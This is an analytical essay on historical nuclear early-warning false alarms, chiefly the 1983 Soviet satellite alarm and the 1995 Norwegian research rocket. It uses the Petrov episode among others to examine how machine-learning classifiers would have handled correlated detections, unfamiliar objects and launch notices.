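Missiles climb, unlike clouds, so the American system already removed bright points that had hardly moved from one ten-second sweep to the next, according to Forden and colleagues.

The grazing view should have made a missile's climb easy to see. As a rough estimate, if the Soviet sensor had 1,000 detectors across a field about four degrees wide, each would have covered about 3 kilometres at the distance of the missile fields. A Minuteman missile burns for about three minutes and is roughly 200 kilometres up when its engines stop. It would have climbed through some 60 detector widths in the two minutes or so between becoming visible and burning out. The glint from a cloud top at 12 kilometres could have drifted sideways as the satellite moved and the Earth turned, but it would have stayed at the bottom of the picture.

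Changes in brightness would also have helped distinguish a missile from a glint of sunlight. A missile's plume grows brighter as it rises above the air that absorbs its light, changes when one stage burns out and the next ignites, and ends after a few minutes. A glint has no stages and may last longer than any missile burns.

None of this would have helped much in the first few scans, when even a real missile has moved only a detector width or two. Several clouds lighting up one after another could look like movement. Very strong sunlight could also have driven the detectors to their maximum reading, which would hide changes in brightness and perhaps spread the bright point into neighbouring detectors. Nobody outside Russia knows whether this happened, or whether the 1983 software checked for movement. If it did not, a handwritten rule that a missile must climb might have been enough to prevent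 the alarm.

A learned classifier could receive the whole series of scans and still ignore movement if brightness alone was enough to fit its training data. The table gives the likely classifications of a single glint, assuming the detectors were not saturated.

| Training | First half-minute | After two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Period-trained, relying on the Montana background | Reject, but would also reject a real attack | The same |
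| Period-trained, with plumes pasted onto Montana | Confirm | Reject if the data held enough bright points that did not climb; otherwise confirm |
| Simulation-trained, diffuse reflection only | Confirm, with a higher score | Probably confirm |
| Simulation-trained, with mirror-like reflection | Abstain | Reject |

These verdicts are much less certain than those for 1980, because they depend on a signal that nobody has published. If the detectors had reached their maximum, the last classifier would probably have kept abstaining and the two before it would have kept confirming. Waiting two minutes would also have used a small part of the half-hour of warning.

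A classifier on the auxiliary channel would have been a useful addition. That channel viewed the scene from the same angle as the main one, so one reflection could have fooled both, but it used different instruments, and the operators saw no launch on it that night. A fusion classifier at the early-warning army's command post would have had one satellite's alarm and no radar track, because missiles launched minutes earlier would still have been far below the radars' horizon. It should have abstained until the radars could have detected missiles. A briefing assistant at Serpukhov-15 would have had the alarm, the clean equipment check and whatever the visual operators reported. That evidence supports abstaining at first and perhaps rejecting the alarm later. How either system would have treated five reported launches instead of one depends on how it combined the reports.

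### Five detections with one cause

Five launch detections give a system much better evidence than one if each could have gone wrong for its own reasons, but not if the same sunlight produced all five.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of an attack are one in a million before any detection, and that a detection has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the detections are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 100, but if they share a cause, only the first does.

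| Detections | Odds of an attack if independent | Odds of an attack if one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 3 | Even | 1 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 to 1 | 1 to 10,000 |

The same five reports thus make an attack either almost certain or very unlikely, depending only on the assumption about how the sensor classifier's errors are related when there is no attack. The results differ by a factor of 100 million, even though the classifier's accuracy is the same in both columns.

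The truth will usually lie between the two columns, but even a little dependence between detections greatly changes the odds of an attack. Suppose a real launch always causes a detection and a false one occurs 1% of the time, for a likelihood ratio of 100. If just 1% of false detections come from a cause that produces all five together, the chance of five false detections is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The five detections together then have a likelihood ratio of 10,000, and the odds of an attack are still only 1 to 100. For even odds, no more than one false detection in 10,000 could have such a cause, which no one could have shown for a satellite system nine months after its acceptance.

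The actual Soviet alarm moved in the direction of the independent column, rising within minutes from one launch to "missile attack" as the count grew. The missile count is a reasonable measure of an attack's size but a poor measure of whether there is one. The count could also affect who saw the alarm first, because according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, alarms went up the chain automatically, "especially if it is not a single launch". A larger patch of shining cloud could therefore have caused a more serious warning to reach the General Staff with less human assessment.

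Forden suggests that if the sun had produced hundreds of false launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles. Podvig disagrees, because he thinks the General Staff would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Either way, 300 glints would have been hardly better evidence of an attack than five, but multiplying 300 scores would give a machine almost unlimited confidence that an attack was under way.

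Designers can avoid this by having the fusion classifier classify a whole episode at once. Detections that begin within minutes of each other, in one satellite's view and under the same lighting, would count as one case in training and in use. The classifier could then learn how often false detections arrive in groups, which it cannot learn by scoring each bright point separately, however many points it is trained on. Podvig reports that alarms reached the General Staff's command post with some regularity, so the records may have contained examples of such groups.

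### A second satellite at a different angle

After the alarm, the Soviet Union began stationing an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. The first operational one, Cosmos 1546, reached its position over the Atlantic in May 1984. It monitored the American missile fields continuously, from a different direction than the satellites in elliptical orbits.

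A cloud that acts like a mirror reflects sunlight in one direction, so a glint that dazzles one satellite should be invisible to another tens of degrees away. Missile exhaust shines in all directions, so both satellites should see it. Forden and colleagues conclude that at least one of the two views would "certainly" be free of reflections at any moment. That is slightly too strong, because the new satellite was of the same type and had the same grazing view, and Podvig notes that direct sunlight and cloud reflections could blind it too. Still, a joint false alarm would require separate clouds to reflect sunlight into each satellite at the same moment.

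Suppose the second satellite would detect a real attack 99% of the time but reports nothing. Its silence then divides the odds of an attack by about 100. If the five detections share one cause, the odds fall from 1:10,000 to 1:1,000,000, their value before any detections. A fusion classifier that had treated the five detections as independent would lower its odds only from 10,000:1 to 100:1 and would still confirm the attack. Designers would therefore still need to combine the first satellite's reports correctly, unless they add a rule that both views must agree.

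Such a rule needs two working satellites in the right places. In September 1983, seven satellites could each watch for six hours a day, so on average fewer than two were in view at a time. It is unclear from published accounts whether a second satellite was watching Montana during the alarm. If one was, and it detected no missiles, a fusion classifier that received both feeds could have rejected the alarm without any new satellite. From December 1986 to December 1987, the Soviet Union had no satellite at its main geostationary position. Forden and colleagues describe a second position, on the far side of the United States, that would have kept one satellite clear of the sun at both sunrise and sunset, but by 2002 Russia had not put a satellite there.

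The problem remains. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a RAND report on accidental nuclear war, Barrett imagines a single Russian satellite in view of the northern United States that detects flares and cannot tell whether they are missile launches, fires at oil and gas facilities or sunlight on high clouds. A second viewing angle would distinguish sunlit clouds from missiles, but not fires, which shine in all directions as missiles do. Radar could rule out both, but its warning would come later. Headlines in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* indicated that Russia apparently had three warning satellites in March 2025, and by January 2026 reported only that they "may not be dead yet". With so few satellites, Russia will often lack a second view.

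Another remedy would be to change the sensor. Reflection can polarise light, making its waves vibrate mainly in one direction, which is why polarising sunglasses reduce glare. Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that nobody had yet tried polarising filters on warning satellites, although a joint US-Russian research project could have tested them. If the filters worked, they would give a classifier information about the source of the light that it could not get from brightness alone, however much it was trained.

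### Whether later recordings make a fair test

A classifier built today with access to Russia's archives would probably reject the 1983 alarm. Because the satellites sent almost all their raw data to the ground, Soviet and Russian engineers could build a detailed record of how the Earth looks in infrared at different hours and seasons. Forden and colleagues write that by 2000 the engineers had more than 15 years of experience and an "enviable" database of natural phenomena. The engineers had also changed the hardware and software to filter out sun reflections.

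That result would break the replay's rule against hindsight, because engineers learned which recordings to label "sunlight on cloud" largely from the 1983 alarm and the investigation that followed.

A fairer test would exclude all recordings and simulations of sun glints from the training data, then test the system on the recorded glints. Testers could repeat this for each known cause of false alarms, leaving out one at a time. Splitting the recordings at random would not be enough, since glints from the same few days would end up in both the training and test data.

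The test would also have fewer independent cases than its size suggests. A thousand recordings of glints represent only one kind of surprise, just as five detections under the same sunlight are one piece of evidence. Even if a classifier rejected ten kinds of false alarm it had never seen, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failing on about a quarter of new kinds. And the archive may grow more slowly in future. Hendrickx expects Russia's newer satellites to process much of their data on board, so unless they also send down the raw images, engineers will lose some of the ordinary background that could help them recognise the next unusual one.

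## The 1995 Norwegian rocket, a real launch of an unfamiliar kind

On 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a real rocket. The uncertainty was about its type and purpose, so a more accurate detector would not have prevented the alarm.

Norwegian and American scientists launched the rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, to study the northern lights. It left the island of Andøya in northern Norway at 06:24 GMT, flew towards the North Pole and fell into the sea about 23 minutes later. The radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, tracked it. Podvig puts its greatest height at about 1,500 kilometres. The planned height was 1,383 kilometres, according to the second-by-second flight plan reproduced in *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022).

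Podvig thinks the alarm probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army, according to Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). President Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase is the terminal for consulting commanders and sending the preliminary command. Podvig doubts Yeltsin's claim because no disinterested source has confirmed it. Pelopidas brought Norwegian, American and Russian participants together for an oral-history workshop. *The closest we came to nuclear war* (Pelopidas, 2016) describes conflicting memories of the event, some alarmed and some untroubled.

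### How a research rocket resembled a Trident

*Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes the Black Brant as roughly the same size as a Trident II, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile. That is wrong by weight, since the Black Brant weighed about six tons and a Trident II weighs nearly sixty. The rocket resembled a Trident in the part of its flight that the radar could observe.

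The radar stood about 730 kilometres east of Andøya, so the curve of the Earth hid everything below about 40 kilometres. According to Forden and colleagues, the first two stages separated out of the radar's view, and the third stopped burning just before it rose over the horizon. In the flight plan, the third stage burned out at 57 kilometres, 55 seconds after launch, and the nosecone came off ten seconds later at 79 kilometres. Forden and colleagues believe that the radar registered the loss of the nosecone, so the rocket must have come into view between those two heights, about a minute after launch.

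The radar would then have tracked a spent stage trailing behind a live one, much as it would after a Trident dropped its first stage. The fourth stage burned for 19 seconds and doubled the rocket's speed to 4.7 kilometres per second. Its heights and speeds were typical of a Trident's second stage, and the nosecone also came off at about the right point for a Trident. Forden and colleagues think the radar's computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm at these signs.

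### One explosion to blind the radars

A single missile flying away from Russia could still have been dangerous as the start of a larger attack. X-rays from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere knock electrons loose from the air at heights of 60 to 80 kilometres, and this air then absorbs radar signals. In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish. Postol estimates that a radar searching the sky behind such an explosion would find nothing for tens of minutes.

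The Black Brant crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow, where a nuclear explosion could have hidden the missiles. Postol's example is a one-megaton bomb exploding at 1,350 kilometres, close to the top of the rocket's planned path. According to a Russian newspaper article that Russia Matters quotes, the Russian military was studying this kind of attack at the time.

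Russian satellites watching the American missile fields detected no launches, but they could not watch the oceans for Tridents. Forden and colleagues calculate that Tridents from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after a radar first detected them, and that Tridents from the Pacific could have done so with no warning.

Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) argues that Russia might have launched its missiles if the same alarm had come during a political crisis. Podvig rates the incident's danger at three out of ten because the Russian system is not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile. His view fits the known procedures better, though a crisis would have put them under strain they did not face in 1995.

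### Three questions in one score

A machine that gives a single score for "attack" combines three questions: whether there is a rocket, what type it is, and whether it is attacking. In 1995 the radar correctly detected a rocket, but its type was unfamiliar and the radar data contained no information about its purpose.

The chance of an attack by a Trident is the product of three probabilities. Suppose a machine gives a 99.9% probability that there is a rocket and a 90% probability that any such rocket is a Trident, and that 1% of Tridents on such a path would be attacking, since navies also fire missiles in tests. The chance of an attack is then about 0.9%. But if the designers trained the machine only on simulated attacks and ordinary days, every Trident in its training data was attacking. Nothing in that data would teach it to distinguish a Trident from an attack, so its score for "attack"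 will be about 90%, a hundred times too high. An officer who receives only that score can't tell which of the three probabilities is poorly supported.

### Replaying the flight minute by minute

Open-set recognition means assigning an object to a known class or identifying it as unknown. A closed-set classifier always chooses a known class. The American satellite system's comparison with known missiles worked similarly, since according to Postol it used "best fit" algorithms.

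The table shows the planned flight replayed with two versions of a sensor classifier trained on simulations, one closed and one open, and with a program that predicts where the rocket will land.

| Time after launch | The rocket | Only known missiles | "Unknown" allowed | Predicted landing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Comes into view | Low scores for several missiles | Abstain | Sea, 460 km north of Andøya |
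| 1½ minutes | Last stage burns out at 156 km | Trident, high score | Probably Trident | Sea, 1,820 km north |
| 3 minutes | Coasts upwards at 500 km | Trident or another missile | Unknown | The same |
| 11½ minutes | Highest point, 1,383 km | The same | Unknown | The same |
| 22 minutes | Falls into the sea | The same | Unknown | Confirmed |

The classifier limited to known missiles would probably have confirmed the suspected attack. Its Trident examples would have come from simulations, because the United States tested the missile far from Olenegorsk. A version trained on data from the period might have had no Trident class and misidentified the rocket as a Russian submarine missile instead, since the radar could have recorded test launches of those missiles from the Barents Sea.

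The classifier that could output "unknown" would have had little advantage in the first minute and a half. Forden and colleagues describe the rocket as indistinguishable from a Trident in powered flight at the radar's resolution, so nothing in the readings would have marked it as unfamiliar. A Trident's third stage would then normally have fired, but the Black Brant had no more engines and began to slow down. By the third minute the track no longer fitted an ordinary Trident flight, and an open-set classifier that used the whole track should have flagged it as unknown.

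"Unknown" would have been the most accurate answer, but it covers a new research rocket, a new missile and a Trident flown in an unusual way. To judge how alarming an "unknown" is, an officer needs to know how often harmless rockets get that label. Scientists had launched about 600 rockets from Andøya since 1962, and only this one is known to have caused such an alarm, or about one in 33 years. At the invented rate of one attack per 1,000 years, the odds of an attack after an "unknown" from this site are about 1 to 30 if every attack begins with a single missile from that direction, and 1 to 300 if one attack in ten does. This estimate, like the one for leaked test data, is based on one event, but it suggests that an unfamiliar rocket is stronger evidence of attack than a screen full of simulated missiles, because it is much rarer.

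### What the landing point leaves open

A system can predict the landing point from physics, without learned classes. Once the engines stop, gravity and a little air resistance determine the rest of the path. The prediction is unreliable while an engine is burning or another stage might still fire. Before the fourth stage fired, the rocket was on course for a point about 460 kilometres north of Andøya, and that stage's 19 seconds of thrust moved the point another 1,360 kilometres north.

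*How Boris saved the Kremlin* (Higgins, 1995) reports Yeltsin's boast that "not a minute passed" before his forces knew where the rocket would come down. This is plausible if he was counting from detection, because under the flight plan the last stage burned out about half a minute after the rocket came into view.

The rocket had the range to reach Moscow, and its landing point was harmless because of the direction it flew. Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the warning system, said that it could have flown 3,500 kilometres on the best path, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is actually about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya, almost exactly the distance the rocket was due to fly on its steep path north.

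A program that calls an alarm false whenever the predicted landing point is outside Russia would have rejected this one within two minutes. It would have been right, but its rule does not account for an attack meant to blind the radars. A bomb set to explode near the top of its path never reaches the predicted landing point, and the program would calculate the same point whether the rocket carried a bomb or scientific instruments. In the Russian newspaper account, the military told Yeltsin that the rocket was not approaching Russia and so could not blind the radars. That does not follow, because a bomb only has to explode in the part of the sky that the radar needs to search.

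The feared explosion would have come at around eleven and a half minutes. Forden and colleagues note reports that Russian leaders followed the rocket for roughly ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, and then ended the alert. A machine could reasonably have abstained until then if Russia planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Such a machine would have been little use to a country that wanted to launch before any explosion, since Postol estimates that it takes 7 to 13 minutes to detect an attack, decide on a response and get the missiles safely away.

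A fusion classifier would also have had the satellites' reports. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, two satellites were covering the American missile fields. If the explosion was meant to hide land-based missiles, those missiles should already have been in flight as the rocket neared its highest point. But suppose that half of all blinding attacks would use land-based missiles and half would use submarines, and that the satellites would detect the land-based missiles 99% of the time. The satellites would then detect nothing in just over half of all blinding attacks, so the absence of a detection would only cut the odds of such an attack by about half.

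The launch point was another clue that the rocket was not a Trident, which is launched at sea. Sokolov recalled that the duty officer reported a launch from Norwegian territory. However, the radar had missed the first minute of flight, and Andøya is a coastal island, so a small error in tracing the path backwards would have put the launch offshore.

On this evidence, a simulation-trained fusion classifier would probably have abstained, or confirmed the attack if its designers had included many blinding attacks in the simulations. The period-trained version might have done better, because its records contained hundreds of launches from Andøya, none of them an attack. It would have rejected the alarm if it relied mainly on the launch site, and abstained if it gave more weight to the unusual track.

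### A notice of a routine launch

Norway's Foreign Ministry had announced the launch in a letter to the embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994. (The Los Angeles Times' *'Missile Attack' on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* dates the notice to 14 December.) The letter, which the Russian Nuclear Forces Project has published, was about an "international scientific rocket campaign". The ministry listed one Black Brant XII and two small weather rockets, which might fly on any day from 15 January to 10 February between 05:00 and 12:00 local time, and gave the areas of sea where each stage would fall.

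The letter may never have reached the radar crew. By one account, the Russian Foreign Ministry failed to pass it on, and by another, it was lost in the mail. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project raises a third possibility, that officials registered the letter but nobody noticed that this rocket would be much bigger than the previous ones. Notices from Andøya were routine after more than 600 launches.

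The ministry did not mention the rocket's weight, speed or maximum height, but a careful reader could have worked out from the landing distances that it was large. The weather rockets were due to land about 100 kilometres from Andøya, and the Black Brant's last stage about 1,820 kilometres away. A rocket has to reach at least 4 kilometres per second to fly 1,820 kilometres.

Under the rules of the replay, if the letter did not reach the warning army, it did not reach the army's fusion classifier either. If someone had forwarded the letter, its effect would have depended on how the designers used it.

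The system's operators could have set it to ignore any launch from Andøya during the announced hours. This would have prevented the alarm but left a gap in warning coverage totaling 189 hours over 27 days. The United States would have known when the gap occurred, because the ministry had sent the timetable to every embassy in Oslo, including the American one.

The designers could instead have trained the classifier on past notices and tracks. Every announced launch in those records was harmless, so the classifier could have fit them perfectly by relying on the notice and ignoring the track. It would then have rejected the false alarm, but also any real attack during the same hours. If it had also learned that announced rockets from Andøya are small, the combination of a routine launch notice and a very large rocket would have been out of distribution, even though both the notice and the track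 were genuine. The classifier could have scored that input as either harmless or an attack, so it should have abstained.

A better method is to compare the track with the figures in the notice. This tests whether the rocket is flying as announced, so its size relative to earlier launches no longer matters. The comparison needs some tolerance. Norwegian officials told the Los Angeles Times that the rocket had climbed to 900 miles and landed 969 miles away (statute miles). That is higher and about 260 kilometres shorter than planned, which suggests a slightly steeper flight, but the landing point was still inside the announced ellipse. If 1% of attacking missiles would head for that ellipse by chance, the match divides the odds of an attack by 100. The method gives no protection against an enemy who has read the notice and copies the flight.

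Higgins describes two other sources the briefing assistant could have used: a notice to airmen on an international aviation network, and radio announcements on the day of the launch giving its time and place. With access to these, either the assistant or a human clerk would probably have rejected the alarm without help from the Foreign Ministry. An assistant that also read the news would have needed to be wary of it, because that afternoon the Interfax news agency, quoting a military source, reported that Russia had shot down a combat missile. Interfax took about 50 minutes to publish a correction.

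Norway later updated its notification procedures. The 1988 Soviet-American agreement on announcing missile launches had not covered the rocket, and Chatham House notes that Russia and Norway still have no such system.

### Two American alarms from real objects

The two American threat assessment conferences that began with real objects show how differently the three questions can go wrong.

On 3 October 1979, the radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, detected what it classified as a submarine-launched missile. It reported the launch "with high confidence", according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The missile was predicted to land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have called in the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He decided against it because no second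 radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

The cause was not obvious even afterwards. Two days later, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a falling Soviet space object now looked less probable as the cause, and that the software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. But a year later Hart and Goldwater blamed an old rocket body, and the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* also describes a space object.

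If the object was a rocket body, the radar misclassified a familiar kind of object. A learned classifier might well have corrected this error, because rocket bodies fall out of orbit regularly and the radar's records should have contained many examples. Allowing the answer "unknown" would have mattered less, since the object belonged to a known class. However, a falling rocket body moves almost horizontally at nearly 8 kilometres per second, unlike a missile climbing from a submarine, so the old software should also have been able to distinguish them with a good track. The track was probably short or poor, and a learned classifier would have received the same one. A fusion classifier could have used the lack of confirmation from the other radars, if they covered the same area, and should have rejected the alarm once the predicted time of impact had passed, if not earlier.

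Real Soviet missiles set off the alarm of 15 March 1980, which began on the evening of the 14th in Washington. Odom noted that launches from the Kuril Islands were "not unusual". The alarm arose because the predicted landing area of one missile included part of North America. A sensor classifier would have correctly reported missiles, and a more accurate one would have done so with even more confidence, because a missile looks the same on a training flight as in an attack.

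Open-set recognition would not have helped either, because the missiles were of a known kind. The program that predicts landing points would have been the most useful, once it had enough tracking data. Early in a flight, the predicted landing area is often wide only because the engines are still burning, and it shrinks when they stop. A fusion classifier should therefore have abstained for the first few minutes and rejected the alarm once the area no longer included North America.

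## What the human skeptics reasoned from, and whether a machine could do the same

The people who doubted the false alarms had the data on their screens, but they could also make phone calls, recall earlier faults and draw on their own opinions about how a war would begin. They had four kinds of reasons for doubt, and more than one kind applied to most alarms.

| Reason for doubt | Alarms in which people used it |
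|---|---|
| No other sensor confirmed the attack | The test data of November 1979, the failed chip of June 1980, the sunlit clouds of 1983, and the Mount Hebo radar's false missile of October 1979 |
| The data followed a pattern that no attack would produce | The failed chip, with its vanishing and mismatched counts, and the test data, in which officers noticed anomalies within a minute |
| The attack made no strategic sense | The sunlit clouds, which produced only five missiles |
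| People knew the system to be unreliable | The sunlit clouds, and the failed chip's second alarm on 6 June 1980 |

The Norwegian rocket of 1995 fits the table badly, because the rocket's path apparently ended that alert. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the Soviet nuclear command system, estimates in *Putin's Dead Hand* (2015), an Arms Control Wonk podcast, that the rocket could have looked threatening for perhaps a minute and a half. A flight away from Russia is a pattern that no attack would produce, unless the attack was meant to blind the radars.

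A fusion classifier could in principle receive the sensor reports and the sequence of missile counts. But the best-known skeptic relied heavily on strategy and the warning system's reputation, which are not in those data.

### Petrov's reasons

Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer during the 1983 false alarm, explained his reasoning more fully than anyone else. According to Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*, he normally worked in an analysis department, had written the instructions for the technical staff and was standing in for a friend that night. Hoffman, who interviewed him at length, calls him "an algorithms guy" who looked after the computer and understood the system much better than his superiors.

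Petrov told Libak that when the first launch appeared, he thought a single missile was not a nuclear war, and he applied the same argument when the count reached five. He had heard in many briefings that an American attack would be massive, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Chatham House adds that he did not expect a first strike to come from only one base. He also considered the motive. The United States had no national missile defence, so if it attacked, it would have lost at least half its population in the retaliation, and he thought the Americans "a militant nation, but not a suicidal one".

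Petrov also had technical reasons to doubt the alert. Podvig mentions that the satellites were new and that false alarms were known to happen. A real missile would have appeared on the monitors as a bright, funnel-shaped mark that grew longer. Petrov had often seen such marks during American test launches, but none appeared that night. He was also suspicious because the computer gave the alert the highest level of reliability. He explained in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that a target first had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under the circumstances.

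The reason that mattered most differs between interviews. It is the missing plume in Libak's, the strength of the alert in the BBC's, and the small number of missiles in Physics Today's. Petrov first told the story after ten years of silence, and some details are wrong. In Libak's article, for instance, the missiles come from a base on the east coast, where the United States had no Minuteman missiles. According to Chatham House, he may have settled on an interpretation without consciously choosing one, in which case some of his reasons may be explanations he found afterwards. A designer who wanted to copy his reasoning would therefore have no reliable way to decide how much weight to give each reason.

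The visual check is especially uncertain. In the BBC's version, operators told Petrov that they had registered no missiles. Podvig writes that the check did not confirm the launch, and Chatham House says that poor weather prevented visual confirmation. If the operators had a clear view and would have spotted a real missile nine times out of ten, their report divides the odds of an attack by about ten, but if they could not see, it changes nothing. The weather seems the least plausible explanation, because a missile soon climbs above any cloud.

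Chatham House also writes that other satellites' readings matched the warning. If so, Petrov dismissed some corroborating evidence as well as noticing that other corroboration was missing. But that account is hard to reconcile with a mirror-like reflection, which would have reached only one satellite.

### Even odds and the cost of a mistake

After weighing all this, Petrov still thought the chance of a real attack was about 50%. He reported a false alarm, although at those odds one would expect him to abstain. He explained the decision by its possible consequences, telling Shuster (2017, *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*) that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war.

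Decision theory expresses this kind of choice as a threshold. If p is the probability of an attack, an officer who wants to minimise the expected harm should confirm the attack only if

p / (1 − p) > harm of a false confirmation / harm of a missed attack

If confirming a false alarm and rejecting a real one are equally harmful, an officer should confirm an alarm only when the probability of an attack is above 50%. If confirming a false alarm is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%, and an officer who thinks the odds are even should reject the alarm. A calibrated classifier with that threshold and a score of 0.5 would have rejected the alarm, as Petrov did, but its designers would have compared the harms long before the alarm, probably in a committee.

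The comparison depends on what an alarm could set off. Podvig also argues in his post on Petrov for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own soil before retaliating. But the nuclear security expert Blair (2014) writes that the Soviets had followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, the policy of firing as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles.

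Podvig's case is much more detailed. He describes a Soviet review of nuclear strategy in the late 1960s that led the government to reject launch on warning, and points out that the radars would have detected missiles too late for it. Either mistake by Petrov could have been fatal if Blair is right, but if Podvig is right, either would have been less serious than is popularly believed. The Soviet Union could still have retaliated after a missed attack, and somebody higher up would probably have caught a false alarm, which Podvig called certain in 2022 and likely in 2025.

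Countries may also weigh the harms differently. Imbrie and Buchanan, in *Hitting the Books*, report that some analysts think American planners worry more about false alarms, while Chinese planners, with a smaller and slower arsenal, worry more about detecting an attack too late. The two countries could then reach opposite verdicts on the same classifier with the same score.

### Five missiles, premise by premise

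Forden and colleagues summarise Petrov's main argument as "nobody starts a war with just five missiles". Written out, it has six steps:

1. American leaders would start a nuclear war only if they expected their country to survive it.
2. Their country could survive only if the first strike destroyed most Soviet missiles.
3. Five missiles cannot do that.
4. If many more missiles were on their way, the satellites would have detected them.
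5. The five missiles are therefore not the start of a war.
6. If they are not the start of a war, there are no missiles.

The arithmetic in step 3 is correct. Five Minuteman missiles carried between 5 and 15 warheads, and the Soviet Union had roughly 1,400 intercontinental missiles in silos. Even if every warhead had destroyed a silo, about 99% of those missiles would have survived.

Petrov's belief, in step 1, that the Americans would act to preserve themselves was more his own view than the Soviet military's. He told Libak that the military trained its officers to believe the Americans might easily decide to attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that the KGB's "main objective" from 1981 was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, and that senior Soviet officials feared a strike under cover of a NATO exercise in 1983. But people who fear a surprise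 attack usually imagine a disarming one, with hundreds of missiles. Their fear would lead them to think an attack more likely, but five missiles would still not be a sensible way to begin it.

Step 4 depends on how much time has passed. In the first minute, five launches could be the first of a thousand, and the argument becomes stronger with every minute that no more appear. The satellites could not detect launches from submarines, so those would not have changed the count.

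The last step of the argument, from "this is not a war" to "there are no missiles", is the weakest. Petrov needed it because he reported a false alarm rather than a small attack. In three kinds of case, either the first conclusion is true and the second is false, or the argument fails at an earlier step.

A small strike could open a larger war. A few warheads might destroy the command posts in Moscow, or a single one might blind the radars. Soviet planners took an attack on the leadership seriously enough to build backup command posts and Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders to the silos by missile if normal communications failed. But missiles from Montana would have been a poor choice for such a strike because they gave half an hour's warning. Missiles from submarines near the coast would have arrived much sooner, as would the Pershing II missiles that NATO was about to station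 in West Germany. The argument that a real attack would involve many missiles therefore holds fairly well for Petrov's alarm, but it would be much less reliable for an alarm from a radar that watches the sea.

An accidental or unauthorised launch is a more serious problem for the argument, because it fits a count of five better than a deliberate attack does. The argument would still be a good guide to whether to retaliate. Podvig cites evidence that Soviet leaders might not have responded to a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have considered it an accident. But leaders who had heard "false alarm" would have had no reason to telephone Washington or warn anyone on the ground. RAND adds a more recent possibility, that the United States might use intercontinental missiles converted to carry conventional warheads. If it launched a few of these,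 satellites and radars would both detect real missiles, but the launch would not be the start of a nuclear war.

Finally, an enemy might learn the rule and exploit it. If Soviet software had rejected every attack of fewer than ten missiles, an attacker who knew this would have had good reason to begin with nine. Small attacks are improbable partly because they achieve so little, and the rule would let them achieve more. An officer's own reasoning is harder to exploit because nobody can be sure that the next officer will reason the same way, although Petrov's reasoning is now famous. The attacker would gain little against a country that waits for explosions before it retaliates, but the gain could be decisive against one that has to launch on warning.

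Bayes' rule shows how much the argument depends on such judgements. Suppose that 80% of false alarms show five missiles or fewer. Planners must estimate the share of real attacks that would begin that way, because no sensor data can settle it. If they estimate 2%, a low count divides the odds of an attack by 40, but if they estimate 20%, it divides them by only 4.

The same calculation makes Petrov's 50% look odd. If the count divided his odds of an attack by 40 and left them even, he must have thought an attack 40 times as likely as not before he considered the count. That is hard to believe, because he distrusted the system from the start. By "50-50" he probably meant that he could not tell.

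### The case against praising human judgement

Podvig, writing about the June 1980 alarms for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, argues that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had direct sensor data showing no attack, but still gave great weight to a display of random numbers.

NORAD's answer on 3 June hardly changed. In Podvig's reconstruction, NORAD declared all clear after three minutes, assessed the information as false after 15 and issued a formal "no" after 29. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless convened a first conference after 14 minutes and raised it to the more serious level after 24. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for this. He suggests that the officers might have done better if their checklist had included the option "I don't trust this thing", but it did not, and nobody felt free to add it. He also asks the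 reader to imagine an assessment by a sophisticated AI system in place of the numbers. Calling NORAD might not resolve the question then, because NORAD might not know how the system had reached its assessment.

SAC's rules required the engine starts, so some of this behaviour was policy rather than poor judgement. Starting an engine is also reversible, so it is weak evidence that anyone would have fired a missile despite what the sensors showed. The higher-level conference is harder to defend, because Hart and Goldwater explain it as a way to end the incident, which does not account for the ten minutes before it.

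Podvig argues that American planners assumed the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and that this influenced both the checklists and the officers' supposedly independent judgement. Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, so they found it easier to dismiss an alarm that came without either. The contrast between June 1980 and September 1983 may therefore be due as much to doctrine as to the people on duty.

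The historical record also has a selection problem because all the known alarms were false. It shows only how people behave when doubt is the right response. An officer who rejected every warning without reading it would have been right every time. Defense Secretary Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead somebody to ignore a real one, and no incident has tested this.

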